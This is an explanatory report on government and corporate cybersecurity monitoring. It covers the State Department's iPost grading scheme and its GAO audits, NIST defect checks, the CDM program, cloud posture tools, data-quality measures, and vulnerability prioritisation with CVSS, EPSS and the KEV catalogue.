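The average determined a grade from A+ to F-, which iPost recalculated every 36 hours in 2009 and later every day. Grading began in July 2008 on a curve, with about as many As as Fs and more Cs than either. The cutoff for an A+ was 40 points per host, equivalent to four vulnerabilities of maximum severity on every computer. State conceded in its reply that this was "hardly laudable", but defended the low standard by arguing that if everyone had started with a D or an F, managers would have seen no pattern of improvement and would not have begun to compete.

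By late 2009 too many sites had As and Bs. In early 2010 the department began tightening the scale in six equal steps, until the same grade would be three times as hard to get. If that lowered the cutoff for an A+ from 40 points to about 13, the sample site would have lost its A+ without any change to its computers. A site's 2009 and 2011 grades are therefore not comparable.

The auditors surveyed officials at 73 sites about how they used iPost, and 40 replied. The sample was not representative, but the replies give some idea of which incentives worked. Of the 40, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week, and 14 of those looked every day. More than half found the numerical scores helpful in deciding what to fix first. Rankings against other sites were less popular, with 22 officials calling them very or moderately helpful, 9 slightly helpful and 7 not helpful at all. Of the 20 who had changed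 how they rolled out patches, 16 said iPost had influenced the change.

One official told the auditors that he fixed vulnerabilities when the letter grade was below an A and could otherwise turn to other work. This is sensible if an A means that a site is safe enough, but under the first grading curve it meant only that the site was doing well compared with others.

### Warning letters and exceptions

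State was supposed to send a warning letter to any site with a grade of C- or below for three months in a row. Between April 2009 and March 2010, 62 of 483 sites got one. GAO found that six more sites should have received letters but did not, and that 33 of those warned should have been warned again. As a result, some senior managers may not have known how badly their sites were doing. State agreed to notify them consistently, and said it already reported persistently bad scores each month to the immediate staff of ambassadors and assistant secretaries.

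The grades could motivate administrators only if administrators believed the grades were fair. In early 2009 embassies complained that their grades had stalled because of a version of Java two generations out of date. This version came with administrative software that headquarters supplied, and the embassies could not replace it. On 28 March 2009, after months of discussion, State moved the points for the outdated Java, 250 in total, from the embassies and consulates to the headquarters executive in charge of developing the software, until the executive could update it.

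State called this an exception and allowed one when a site could not fix a problem itself or when the scanner kept reporting a fault that did not exist. In the Java case, the transfer made the right person responsible, which a certification report covering one system at a time might well not have done. But it did not remove the risk, because the old Java was still on the embassies' computers. GAO also found that some exceptions had lasted a year or more without the written plan and deadline that federal procedure required, and that State had no set process for an accountable official to accept the risk in the meantime.

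### Three versions of the 90% reduction

Streufert told the November 2009 conference that State had cut its high-risk vulnerabilities by 90% in one year. In its reply to the auditors, the department reported an 89% reduction in "measured cyber security risk" on personal computers and servers in the year to July 2009, rising to 93% by July 2010. In 2012 he told FedTech that there had been "a factor-of-10 reduction of risk" in the first twelve months. All three presumably describe the same fall in points, but they are different claims. A count of serious vulnerabilities leaves out the less serious ones, measured risk depends on the scoring rules, and unqualified risk would include all the risks iPost did not measure.

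Because the scoring cubes each vulnerability's severity, a host's score can fall much faster than its number of vulnerabilities. For example, a host with five vulnerabilities of severity 10 and ten of severity 4 scores 56.4. If an administrator repairs the five worst, the score drops by 89%, to 6.4, while two-thirds of the vulnerabilities remain. Those were the right repairs to make first, and the host is probably much safer, but the 89% is not the share of problems solved.

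The total could also fall without any repairs. GAO warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean a lower risk, because State curved scores, moved them between offices through exceptions, and transferred responsibility for some overseas hosts to domestic units. State curved scores partly because a new vendor's scanner scored groups of vulnerabilities differently from the old one, and the department did not want to penalize sites for the change. Exceptions and transfers would lower one site's score and raise another's, leaving the department's total unchanged unless State excluded the excepted points.

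An auditor could not easily have worked out how much of the fall in scores came from repairs, because State kept the summary scores permanently but generally overwrote the detailed results with each new scan. At the time of the audit, State was only just introducing a policy of keeping the detailed results for two or three scans.

Streufert also said at the conference that continuously updated data had cut the cost of certifying and accrediting systems by 62%. This is the department's own figure, and Route Fifty does not compare the saving with the cost of building and running iPost. The figure is also somewhat at odds with the audit's finding that State had not used iPost's results to update the security plan, the assessment report or the list of planned repairs for OpenNet, the unclassified network that iPost monitored. OpenNet still went through certification every three years. The savings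 may have come from State's other systems, or from cheaper ways of producing the same documents.

### What the auditors found in the data

State scheduled a vulnerability scan of every Windows host every seven days. GAO checked eight weeks of results from the summer of 2010 at 15 sites, or 120 weekly scans. It chose the sites to cover a range of sizes, bureaus and locations.

| Share of the site's Windows hosts that the scan checked | Share of the 120 scans |
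|---|---|
| All | 7% |
| 80 to 99% | 54% |
| 40 to 79% | 11% |
| Under 40% | 28% |

*The third row is what remains after subtracting the audit's published figures from 100%.*

A scan that reaches 95% of a site's computers is quite good, since some machines are always switched off. The bigger concern is that ten of the 15 sites had at least one week in which the scanner checked none of their hosts and nobody ran a replacement scan. Because the misses were clustered, vulnerabilities would have gone unnoticed for longer, on average, than the 3.5 days that a perfect weekly schedule implies.

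Some errors counted against the sites. Results from some parts of the world took up to three days to reach iPost, and many hosts at six of the 15 sites received penalties for missing scans even though the scans had taken place.

iPost's own reports also disagreed about how many hosts the department was monitoring, with totals from about 84,000 to 121,000. The number matters because it is what iPost divided by. The same raw points spread over 121,000 hosts instead of 84,000 would give an average 31% lower. The auditors did not say which total went into the department-wide average, so the actual effect is unknown.

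The program scored only Windows hosts. It left out about 5,000 routers and switches, along with firewalls, mainframes, databases and intrusion detection devices, any of which could give an attacker a route to the Windows hosts. Officials said they had wanted to prove the idea first on the most common type of device, for which they already had good tools. They were considering adding others. The score also left out contingency planning, physical protection and staff screening.

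The auditors were also concerned about the scoring software. State had no written test plan for new versions of iPost and had not documented any tests of whether the scripts that calculated the scores followed the published rules.

Despite these shortcomings, GAO concluded that iPost had improved the department's security by giving administrators more timely information and motivating them to act on it, and that they fixed vulnerabilities faster than before. It thought the problem arose when managers treated the score as a complete measure of risk.

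### The department's replies

State accepted two of the seven recommendations, partly accepted two, and rejected three. It agreed to write a monitoring strategy and to send its warnings reliably. It refused to put iPost's results into OpenNet's security documents, to document its checks on the accuracy of the data, or to name in iPost the person responsible for each site.

The State Department's general objection was that GAO was asking for a return to paper reports. The department had compared two scans taken 15 days apart and counted 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over three years, so it argued that any report it wrote would be out of date before anyone could file it. It also said that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable" and that OMB required only adequate security. GAO answered that it had never asked State to monitor every control. GAO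 objected to presenting a score for part of the network as a complete view of risk.

The department had a strong case about the binders, but the auditors had asked for a written procedure for checking that the scanner reached each host. Such a procedure does not go out of date when software changes, and the scan results from that summer suggest that the department needed one. Its refusal to name site managers is harder to defend, because the program depended on local responsibility. When the auditors tried to find the right people for their survey, they found confusion about who was responsible for some units and got wrong answers for several.

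State had reason to resist, because its program had won an award from the National Security Agency in 2009 and had become the reformers' best example. Paller's organisation, SANS, gave it another award in 2011, and Streufert left early the next year for a senior cybersecurity post at Homeland Security. He had been more cautious in his claims about the program than some of its admirers, telling the 2009 conference that the department did not regard risk scoring as "a silver bullet".

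### Reported incidents rose during the program

Reported attacks rose while the scores were falling. FedTech says incidents at the department nearly quadrupled between 2008 and 2010. State's reply gives 2,104 for 2008 and more than 3,000 for the first six months of 2010. That is nearly three times the 2008 rate, so either the second half of 2010 was much worse or the magazine used a different count.

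These numbers are weak evidence of whether iPost prevented successful attacks. The department counted service tickets that its staff opened after embassies and offices reported an incident, and some tickets may have recorded attacks that failed. Staff who look at a security dashboard every day may also report more incidents. The proportion of attacks involving malicious software rose from 39% to 84% over the same period. On State's figures, such attacks increased about sixfold, while the yearly rate of all other kinds fell by roughly a quarter. Attackers may have changed their methods, or the department may have become better at recognising malicious software.

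A better test would have compared intrusions on high-scoring and low-scoring hosts, or at sites that joined the program earlier and later. Neither the audit nor the department's reply makes such a comparison. The incident figures do show that the tenfold fall in measured risk did not bring a similar fall in reported attacks.

### What GAO found in 2023

The department's early lead did not last. GAO's *State Needs to Expeditiously Implement Risk Management and Other Key Practices* (2023) found that State had documented a risk management program that met federal requirements but had not fully carried it out. State had no department-wide continuous monitoring program at its bureaus and posts. It was still using 23,689 hardware systems that were no longer supported, and some of its operating system software had lost support more than 13 years earlier, around the time of the first iPost grades.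 In 2018, a breach of the unclassified email system, part of OpenNet, had exposed employees' data.

The auditors blamed much of this on the way the department was organised. Bureaus bought much of their own equipment, ran many of their own systems and obtained their own funding, and the chief information officer had limited power over them. Streufert had complained of similar conditions in 2009, when he used grades to influence offices he did not control. The 2023 report does not explain what became of iPost, and its findings cover far more than the Windows computers that iPost scored. State accepted all 15 of the new recommendations, including one to give the chief information officer access to equipment at bureaus and posts for continuous monitoring. The department's 2019 cybersecurity strategy had listed department-wide security monitoring as a capability it still needed to develop.

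## Collecting control telemetry and comparing it with the intended state

Several of iPost's problems arose before scoring began, because scanner data was faulty or missing. Tracing one automated check from start to finish shows where such problems come from.

### One check, from setting to finding

Suppose the invoice company moves its files into rented cloud storage, and managers decide that no storage folder may be public. The rule needs an exception, because the pictures on the company's website are in a folder that everyone must be able to read. An engineer therefore writes the intended state as a list of the company's folders, each marked "private" or "public".

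A program then collects the actual settings. Cloud providers offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that customers' software can use to read and change the services they rent. The program logs in with an account that can read settings but not change them, then retrieves the name and access setting of every folder. It records the settings with the time it read them and compares them with the list.

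| Folder | Intended state | Observed state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website pictures | Public | Public | Match |
| Payroll | Private | Private | Match |
| Invoices | Private | Public | Finding |
| Old backups | Not on the list | Private | Finding |
| Contracts | Private | No answer | Unknown |

The invoices folder has the fault managers were worried about. The old backups are private, but nobody put them on the list, so the company may not know who looks after them or whether it still needs them. The provider returned no setting for the contracts, perhaps because the program's account lacks permission to read it. The program has to report this setting as unknown, because if it only counted public folders, it would treat the contracts as safe, much as a missed scan could improve a site's score in iPost.

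To fill in the third column, the programmer has to work out the combined effect of several settings. In a typical cloud service, a folder can become public through its own permissions or through a separate access policy, and someone can also share a single file inside a private folder. An account-wide block may override all of these. A check that reads only the folder's permissions will miss the shared file and raise a false alarm about a folder that the block has already closed.

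For the invoices, the program records the folder, the rule, the intended and observed values, and the time. It then looks up the owner, usually from a label that engineers attached when they created the folder. If there is no label, the finding may sit in a queue that nobody reads. The owner can make the folder private, have the list corrected if the folder ought to be public, or ask for an exception. After a repair, the finding should stay open until a later reading shows the folder is private, since the engineer may have changed the wrong one.

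### NIST's defect checks

NIST published a formal version of this method in 2017 as Internal Report 8011. The original edition uses the term "defect check" for each automated comparison of the actual state with the intended state, which NIST calls the "desired state". A draft revision, *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), keeps the method but renames the defect check a "sub-capability test", which is harder to understand.

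Their simplest example is a policy that locks a user's account after three failed logins. If a device locks accounts only after five, the check reports a defect. A device that locks them after two also differs from the policy, although it is stricter, so the specification has to include the range of acceptable values as well as the preferred one.

Some specifications describe what is usual rather than what is right. For example, an employee may normally log in from one region between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A login at midnight may mean that someone has stolen her password, or that she is working late. Takamura and Licata treat such a difference as a symptom of a possible problem. They use these expected states mostly to detect and respond to unusual events, which is closer to intrusion detection than to posture monitoring.

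To decide what to check, Takamura and Licata start with six steps of an attack, from getting in to achieving the objective, and ask what defence would stop each one. They write a test of whether that defence is working, then search NIST's catalogue of controls for those that support it, rather than writing one test for each control.

One such test looks for unauthorized devices on a network. The actual state is the set of devices that the monitoring tools have found, and the desired state is the set that somebody has authorized. The defects are the devices in the first set that are missing from the second:

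defects = found devices − authorized devices

If the tools find devices A, B, C and D, and the authorized list contains A, B and E, then C and D are defects. Device E produces no defect under this test, although it may be a stolen laptop, so the organisation needs another test for authorized devices that the tools did not find.

Takamura and Licata assign each response to a different person. The device's manager can remove the device, the keeper of the authorized list can add it to that list, and a system owner or senior official can accept the risk. This separation matters because the person who has to make the repair should not also be able to clear the finding by editing the list.

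A test built around a purpose will catch a failure whichever control caused it, but it cannot identify that control. At least nine provisions of NIST's catalogue support the test for unauthorized devices, so someone has to investigate each failure. The draft recommends asking first whether the observed state or the intended state was wrong. An administrator may have connected an unpatched machine without permission, or may have done everything properly except update the list of authorized devices. A defect that keeps returning may have another cause. In one of the draft's examples, administrators connect unpatched machines because they cannot patch them until the machines are on the network, so reprimanding the administrators would not help.

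Takamura and Licata allow automated testing to replace manual testing once it is at least as complete and timely. That standard is easy to meet if manual testing covers only a small sample of machines every three years. It also doesn't account for a manual assessor's chance to notice that the rule itself makes no sense.

The method is still more a design than a finished product. The 2025 draft lists twelve areas of defence in its table of attack steps, but NIST had published detailed volumes for only three by then. NIST's *Automation Support for Control Assessments* summarises a 2023 internal review of ways to make the method easier to adopt.

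### What each source of telemetry misses

No single tool can supply the actual state of every control. Organisations usually combine five sources.

| Source | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Probes addresses from another machine, sometimes after logging in | Machines that are off, elsewhere or behind a firewall; most internal settings if it cannot log in |
| Software agent | A program on the machine reports its patches and settings | Any machine without the agent, or where the agent has stopped |
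| Cloud interface | The provider reports what the customer rents and how it is set up | Accounts the company does not know about; much of what runs inside a rented machine |
| Identity directory | Lists user accounts, groups and privileges | Accounts created directly on a machine or in an outside service |
| Asset inventory | Lists what the organisation bought or registered | Anything nobody registered; the current state of what it lists |

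Each source misses different machines, so the sources are most useful when compared. Suppose a scanner finds 900 machines, agents report from 800, and 750 appear in both lists. At least 950 machines exist, of which the scanner missed 50 and 150 have no working agent. Neither tool could have supplied those figures alone, and any machines that both missed remain uncounted.

The comparison only works if the company can tell which records describe the same machine. A scanner may identify a laptop by its network address, while an agent uses its serial number. The laptop's address may change when it moves from the office's wired network to the wireless one, and a different laptop may have the old address the next day. Poor matching can count one machine more than once, or merge the records of two machines and hide the one in worse condition.

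A directory shows whether an account is active, but the personnel department's records show whether its owner has left. A check for abandoned accounts therefore depends on how quickly that department records departures and whether the two systems use the same name for the same person.

### SCAP and OSCAL

Tools also need common definitions of what they are testing. Two scanners could once give the same software flaw different names and test for it differently, so an agency that used both could not easily combine the results. To fix this, NIST brought together a set of shared formats called the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP). OMB created demand for it by ordering agencies in 2007 to adopt standard settings for Windows XP and Vista, and then to check those settings with SCAP tools.

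SCAP includes standard names for software flaws, products, and settings; a format for checklists; and a language for writing tests. The two main parts of a test are the thing to inspect, such as the Windows setting that limits failed logins, and the value it should have, such as three or fewer. Any tool that follows the format should reach the same result on the same machine. This lets an agency change suppliers without rewriting its rules, but if a shared test contains a mistake, every tool that runs it will repeat the mistake.

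SCAP works best for conventional computers. Cloud providers' systems hold the setting that makes a folder public, and cloud tools generally test such settings with rules in their own formats.

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) gives security plans, lists of controls and assessment results a structure that software can read. An agency could use it, for example, to pull out every supplier's answer on two-factor login without opening hundreds of documents. NIST (2025) presents it as a way to modernise manual, paper-based work.

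OSCAL's main intended user was FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for use by agencies. In a proposal from early 2026, FedRAMP dates the start of its joint work with NIST to 2016, while the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates it to 2018. The Foundation's timeline puts the first complete version in 2021 and the first OSCAL submissions to FedRAMP in 2022. But in 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under its established procedure, and none of the submissions used OSCAL.

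FedRAMP attributes this to a chicken-and-egg problem. Agencies had no reason to buy tools for reading structured packages because suppliers weren't producing any, and suppliers had no reason to produce them because agencies lacked the tools to read them. FedRAMP proposed requiring new packages to be machine-readable from 30 September 2026 and revoking the certification of existing services that still failed to comply a year later. Suppliers could use OSCAL or another public format that at least five of them had agreed to maintain.

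A structured document is not necessarily better evidence, because an engineer's false claim that all storage is private is still false when written in OSCAL. FedRAMP made a similar point by quoting NIST, which wondered in a 1990 review whether agencies' security plans were "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". The proposal therefore also encourages suppliers to replace written descriptions with what it calls deterministic telemetry, meaning data that come directly from an authoritative source and that someone else could reproduce. Text from generative AI does not qualify, even if it is accurate.

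### The federal Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program

The largest attempt to collect this kind of data across many organisations is the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program. Homeland Security established it in 2012, the year Streufert arrived there from the State Department. The program was meant to give each agency tools to monitor its own network, and to give the government a combined view it had never had. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the latest audit of the program, reports an estimated cost of about $10 billion through 2031.

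Tools on an agency's network send information about devices and software to a collection point, which compares it with the intended state, such as a federal benchmark for settings. The results go to a dashboard at the agency. CISA, the part of Homeland Security that now runs the program, has a federal dashboard that queries the agency dashboards. OMB uses the federal dashboard to oversee the whole civilian government.

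CDM divides its work into four areas. Asset management covers what is on the network, and identity and access management covers who is using it. Network security management and data protection management were meant to follow.

The program encouraged agencies to join by paying for the initial installation and negotiating group prices for tools. It also gave a large role to private contractors called integrators, which install and configure the tools and troubleshoot the data. Some of the money that reformers had hoped to take from report-writers therefore went to another set of contractors. After installation, agencies pay the running costs themselves. Of the 23 large civilian agencies that GAO surveyed, 15 reported difficulty with these costs, and 12 reported problems with staff turnover outside the agency, including at the integrators.

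The program has had more success connecting agencies than getting them to fully implement its security capabilities. Program manager Matt House said at a June 2026 conference that every agency was on the dashboard, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*. MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Scale SIEM as a Service Across Federal Agencies* reports that CISA runs more than 115 deployments of the program's data platform at 94 agencies. But in GAO's survey, 21 of the 23 agencies had not fully implemented network security and data protection, and several were waiting for guidance from CISA.

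GAO concluded that CDM had met its goals of reducing agencies' exposure to attack and improving their response to incidents. It found that CDM had only partly met its other two goals, which were to give a clear view of the government's posture and to simplify the reports the law requires.

The evidence for the first conclusion is rather thin. Officials at 22 agencies said the program helped reduce exposure, and GAO confirmed that the tools were in place, but the report gives no before-and-after count of vulnerabilities or wrong settings. The officials are well placed to judge the program, but they also help run it, and Homeland Security pays for part of it.

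Twenty of the 23 agencies reported problems with data quality or with combining data from different sources, and 16 had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Four agencies said CDM helped automate their reports to OMB. Seven had to correct the data by hand, three of them every time and the other four between 20% and 50% of the time.

GAO had already found these problems in 2020, when it reported that the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration had not effectively put in place all the key requirements for asset management. It recommended that contractors supply a unique identifier for each piece of hardware. Agencies cannot reliably count their machines without these identifiers, and Homeland Security has since arranged for contractors to supply them. GAO also recommended that agencies compare their settings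 with the benchmarks, which they must do to get findings from their telemetry.

GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for fixing the data. Homeland Security formally agreed, but replied that improving data quality was a continuing responsibility that milestones could not drive. This is partly true, because devices and tools change every week. But a continuing task can still have targets, such as halving the number of duplicates by a certain date. Without targets, an agency can describe the same problem as work in progress for years. In May 2026 GAO still listed this recommendation and the other three as open.

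Agencies have also kept some control over what CISA can observe. OMB wanted CISA to have access to the software that watches agencies' individual computers for signs of attack. By March 2025, only five of the large agencies had fully connected to the system that provides it, and five more had partly connected. CISA told GAO that it could not force the rest to connect. House announced in June 2026 that CISA had finished helping agencies deploy such software, but this does not settle GAO's complaint, which was about CISA's ability to see the results.

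The government is nonetheless relying more heavily on CDM. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive on prioritising security updates. It requires civilian agencies to automate vulnerability reporting through the CDM dashboard, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Within 180 days, they must also start continuously identifying every asset that outsiders can reach and labelling it by organisation, environment, exposure and type. If those labels are wrong, an agency may patch the wrong machines first.

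### How cloud posture management became a product

CDM began with office networks and has been slow to adapt to cloud infrastructure. Five of the 23 agencies told GAO that it was no help at all in managing their cloud assets. Private companies had started buying separate tools for this several years earlier.

In a company's own data centre, putting a new server on the internet usually required a purchase order, a technician and a firewall change. In the cloud, an engineer can create a hundred servers with one command and expose any of them to the internet with another. The provider secures the buildings and the underlying machines, but customers are responsible for their own settings.

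Rented machines may also disappear before anyone examines them. If a server exists for six hours and a scanner takes one snapshot a week, the chance that the scan catches it is 6/168, or less than 4%. A program that reads the provider's records every hour will catch it at least five times.

Tools can read this often because the provider must already know what each customer is renting in order to run it and bill for it. GigaOm, an analyst firm, describes posture tools as collecting configuration data and event records through the providers' interfaces. The customer does not have to install an agent on every server or guess which addresses to scan. Within an account that the tool can fully read, the list of rented resources is likely to be far more complete than an office inventory. The tool will still miss an account that a department opened with its own credit card.

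Exposed storage gave vendors an easy way to explain the need for posture management. *The Evolution of Cloud Security Posture Management*, an article from a security software vendor, counts more than a dozen large incidents involving Amazon's storage service in 2017 and 2018. It describes early products that found wrong settings, assessed the risk and checked compliance, and later ones that fixed the settings automatically. Automatic repair can close an exposed folder within minutes, but it can also take down a company's website if nobody has recorded that the folder holding the site's pictures is meant to be public.

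Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, helped make these tools a recognised category called cloud security posture management. It published a report on the category and recommended that security managers start a project in 2019. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* repeats this advice and Gartner's warning to sign only short contracts while the market was changing. Sonrai Security, another vendor, announced that the report had named it as a representative provider, and quoted the report's claim that customers' mistakes cause nearly all successful attacks on cloud services.

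Everyone involved stood to gain from that claim, which gave vendors a market, gave Gartner a subject to advise on, and blamed cloud providers' customers rather than the providers. It may still be broadly right, as the storage incidents suggest, but the vendors repeat it without giving a count of attacks or defining a mistake. If a thief steals an employee's password, one analyst might blame the customer for not requiring a second login factor, while another might not call it a configuration problem.

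Buyers also had to distinguish the new tools from related products. Rapid7's *What Is Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM)* (2019), published by a scanner vendor, acknowledges that it was hard to keep track of what each category included. TechTarget's *CASB CSPM CWPP emerge as future of cloud security* separates posture tools, which monitor cloud infrastructure for weaknesses, from access brokers, which enforce rules on traffic between users and cloud services. A third kind of product protects programs running inside rented machines. A company could buy a posture tool and wrongly assume that it did all three jobs.

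### Coverage, freshness and accuracy

A dashboard can be green because the controls are in place or because the data are missing. Three measures help to tell which:

- Scan coverage is the share of the assets that should be checked that were checked in a given period.
- Freshness is the share of the checked assets whose latest data are recent enough for the decision at hand.
- Accuracy is the share of records that match the true state of the asset.

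Takamura and Licata call the first two completeness and timeliness, and recommend an alarm when either falls below a level the organisation has chosen. They warn that incomplete data tend to make the total risk look too low.

Suppose a company has 1,000 assets, with coverage of 90%, freshness of 80% and accuracy of 95%. The tools checked 900 assets. Of these, 720 have recent data. If errors are as common in recent records as in old ones, 684 have data that are both recent and correct:

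0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684

The company has current, correct data on only about 68% of its assets, even though each figure might look respectable in a monthly report. The assumption of independence makes little difference, since the result would be 67.5% if all 45 wrong records were among the recent ones and 72% if they were all among the old ones.

Independence matters much more when the company draws conclusions about assets it has no reliable records for, because the machines that the tools miss are often the ones that nobody maintains. If 2% of the 684 well-monitored assets have a serious fault, compared with 20% of the other 316, then about 77 assets are faulty and only 14 of them are in the reliable records. The true fault rate would be nearly 8%, but the company would estimate 2% if it used only those records.

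Coverage also depends on knowing how many assets exist. If the company has 1,100 assets because 100 never entered the inventory, its coverage is 82% instead of 90%, and the share with current, correct data falls to 62%. OMB's rule that agencies must report at least 90% of government-furnished equipment through CDM has the same weakness. Many agencies have duplicate records, which can make an agency seem to meet the target when it doesn't.

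Accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure, because checking it requires a second source that is more reliable than the first. A practical way is to pick records at random and have someone examine the machines they describe. The sample has to be fairly large, because if five out of 100 records prove wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 folders are public, and a check misclassifies 5% of public folders and 5% of private ones. It will find 19 of the public folders and raise 49 false alarms about private ones, so only 28% of the folders it flags are public. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may soon stop checking the alerts.

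For this reason, Takamura and Licata separate a test's sensitivity, its ability to find every real defect, from its specificity, its ability to avoid false alarms. Adjusting a test to improve one usually makes the other worse. They suggest running a highly sensitive test first, then a highly specific one on whatever the first one flags. In the example, the second test would examine 68 folders instead of 1,000, so it could be slower or done by a person.

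### Controls that software cannot check

Of an assessor's three methods, Takamura and Licata automate only testing. Many controls also need someone to examine documents or interview staff.

Their example of a control on mobile devices shows that software can sometimes check only part of a single requirement. An assessor has to determine whether the organisation has set rules for configuring and connecting its phones, whether it has guidance for staff, and whether it authorizes the phones' connection. Software can compare the phones on the network with an authorized list. It can also confirm that a file called "guidance" exists, but not that an employee who read it would know how to protect a phone in a hotel.

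Tools can also check only part of contingency planning. A tool can report that last night's backup finished, but not whether staff could restore the invoices during a long power cut. For personnel screening, a database can show when each background check was done, but not how thorough it was. Physical protection, incident handling and the choice of the intended state also depend largely on human judgement.

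Such controls can stay on a slower manual schedule, which is reasonable for those that seldom change, but managers often count something related instead. One of the desired behaviours in NIST's draft is that users check where an email came from before they click on its links. No sensor records whether they do, so companies send staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks, or count how many people finished the training course. The click rate is fairly close to the behaviour that matters, but the completion rate can reach 100% without anyone becoming more careful.

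Organizations may also give less money and attention to controls that have no numerical measure. FedRAMP's proposal would strengthen this incentive by ranking cloud services higher in its marketplace if they supply deterministic telemetry. Services with hand-drawn diagrams would carry a warning that these are "artisanal artifacts and may be unreliable". The warning is fair for network diagrams, which software can draw more accurately from the real settings. But a supplier that wants a better ranking has more reason to automate another check of its storage than to rehearse a power cut, even if the rehearsal would do more for its customers. Listing the manual controls on the same dashboard, each with the date and result of its last human review, would at least show which ones are being neglected.

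## Turning findings into risk scores and deadlines

A monitoring tool usually produces more findings than anyone can fix in a week, so someone has to decide which to fix first. Security teams' methods for this are most developed for software flaws, because these have a public register. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each known flaw a number. ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that the program had published more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026.

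### Severity: CVSS

To rate a flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the severity scale that iPost used, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. Each answer has a numerical value. In version 3.1, which is still common, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is:

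impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. V depends on whether the attacker can attack over a network, K on how complex the attack is, P on what account the attacker needs, and U on whether a user has to be tricked into helping.

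Suppose a flaw in the invoice server's web software lets anyone on the internet take complete control of the server. A total loss counts as 0.56 in each of the three categories, so the impact is 5.87. The other four values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so the exploitability is 3.89. Together, these give a score of 9.8. If the attacker first needed an administrator's account, P would fall to 0.27 and the score to 7.2.

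NIST took up the system early, and *The common vulnerability scoring system (CVSS)* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007) dealt with its use in federal agencies. But the basic score describes a flaw in general, without accounting for whether attackers are using it or how sensitive the data on the affected server is. Like the State Department, many organisations skip the optional adjustments for these two factors.

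Attackers also use flaws with modest scores. On 25 November 2026, CISA announced ten flaws that attackers were exploiting. Their scores ranged from 5.3 to 10, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026). Three flaws in one videoconferencing product scored below 6. A team that patched only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left all three open.

### Probability: EPSS

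The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Sasha Romanosky, who co-wrote the NIST report on CVSS, helped create EPSS. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes an updated estimate for each CVE daily.

The estimates come from a statistical model whose inputs include the flaw's age, the product it affects, its CVSS answers and whether anyone has published working attack code. Security companies supply records of attacks that their sensors detected, and the developers use these records to train the model on which combinations of inputs tend to precede attacks.

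An EPSS score estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world, which managers can easily mistake for the chance of an attack on their own company. If a company has 100 independent flaws with an EPSS score of 1% each, the chance that somebody somewhere will exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance of a break-in at that company is probably far lower.

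The training data have gaps too. A sensor usually recognises an attack because someone has written a rule for detecting it, so quiet attacks on an obscure product may never reach the model. EPSS also has no built-in cut-off, so someone still has to decide whether a 2% chance justifies an emergency repair.

### Evidence of use: the known-exploited catalogue

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which dates from 2021, lists flaws based on reliable evidence that attackers have exploited them or tried to, rather than on predictions. To be listed, a flaw must also have a CVE number and a clear way to fix it. Each entry has a due date for federal agencies.

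The weakness of this method is delay. On 13 October 2026 the security firm Volexity reported that attackers had combined three flaws to break into a fully patched Ivanti remote-access device. CISA listed one of the flaws that day, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. Another, which let the attackers raise their privileges, had no patch yet. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA listed it on 30 October, after Ivanti had updated its advisory. For those 17 days, anyone relying on the catalogue alone would have treated the flaw as unexploited.

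The catalogue also does not distinguish widespread damage from failed attempts. On 26 October CISA listed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Three days earlier the security firm CrowdStrike had reported probing and failed attacks but no successful ones, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, as saying his company saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the public announcement. Listing the flaws was sensible, but an administrator could not learn from the entry alone how often the attacks worked.

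Garrity says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw. He works for VulnCheck, which sells a larger catalogue than CISA's, but the Ivanti case supports at least the first part of his claim.

### Recall, precision and the cost of a miss

Suppose a company has 1,000 open vulnerabilities, and attackers will exploit 50 of them. The company can use one of two rules to decide which to repair. A rule's recall is the share of the 50 exploited vulnerabilities that it flags, and its precision is the share of the vulnerabilities it flags that attackers exploit.

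| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws flagged | 500 | 60 |
| Exploited flaws among them | 40 | 35 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 80% | 35/50 = 70% |
| Precision | 40/500 = 8% | 35/60 = 58% |
| Exploited flaws missed | 10 | 15 |

*Invented figures.*

If the staff can repair only 60 flaws in time, rule B is much better because they can finish its list and fix 35 of the flaws that matter. With rule A they would have to pick 60 from a list of 500, and a random choice would include only about five that matter.

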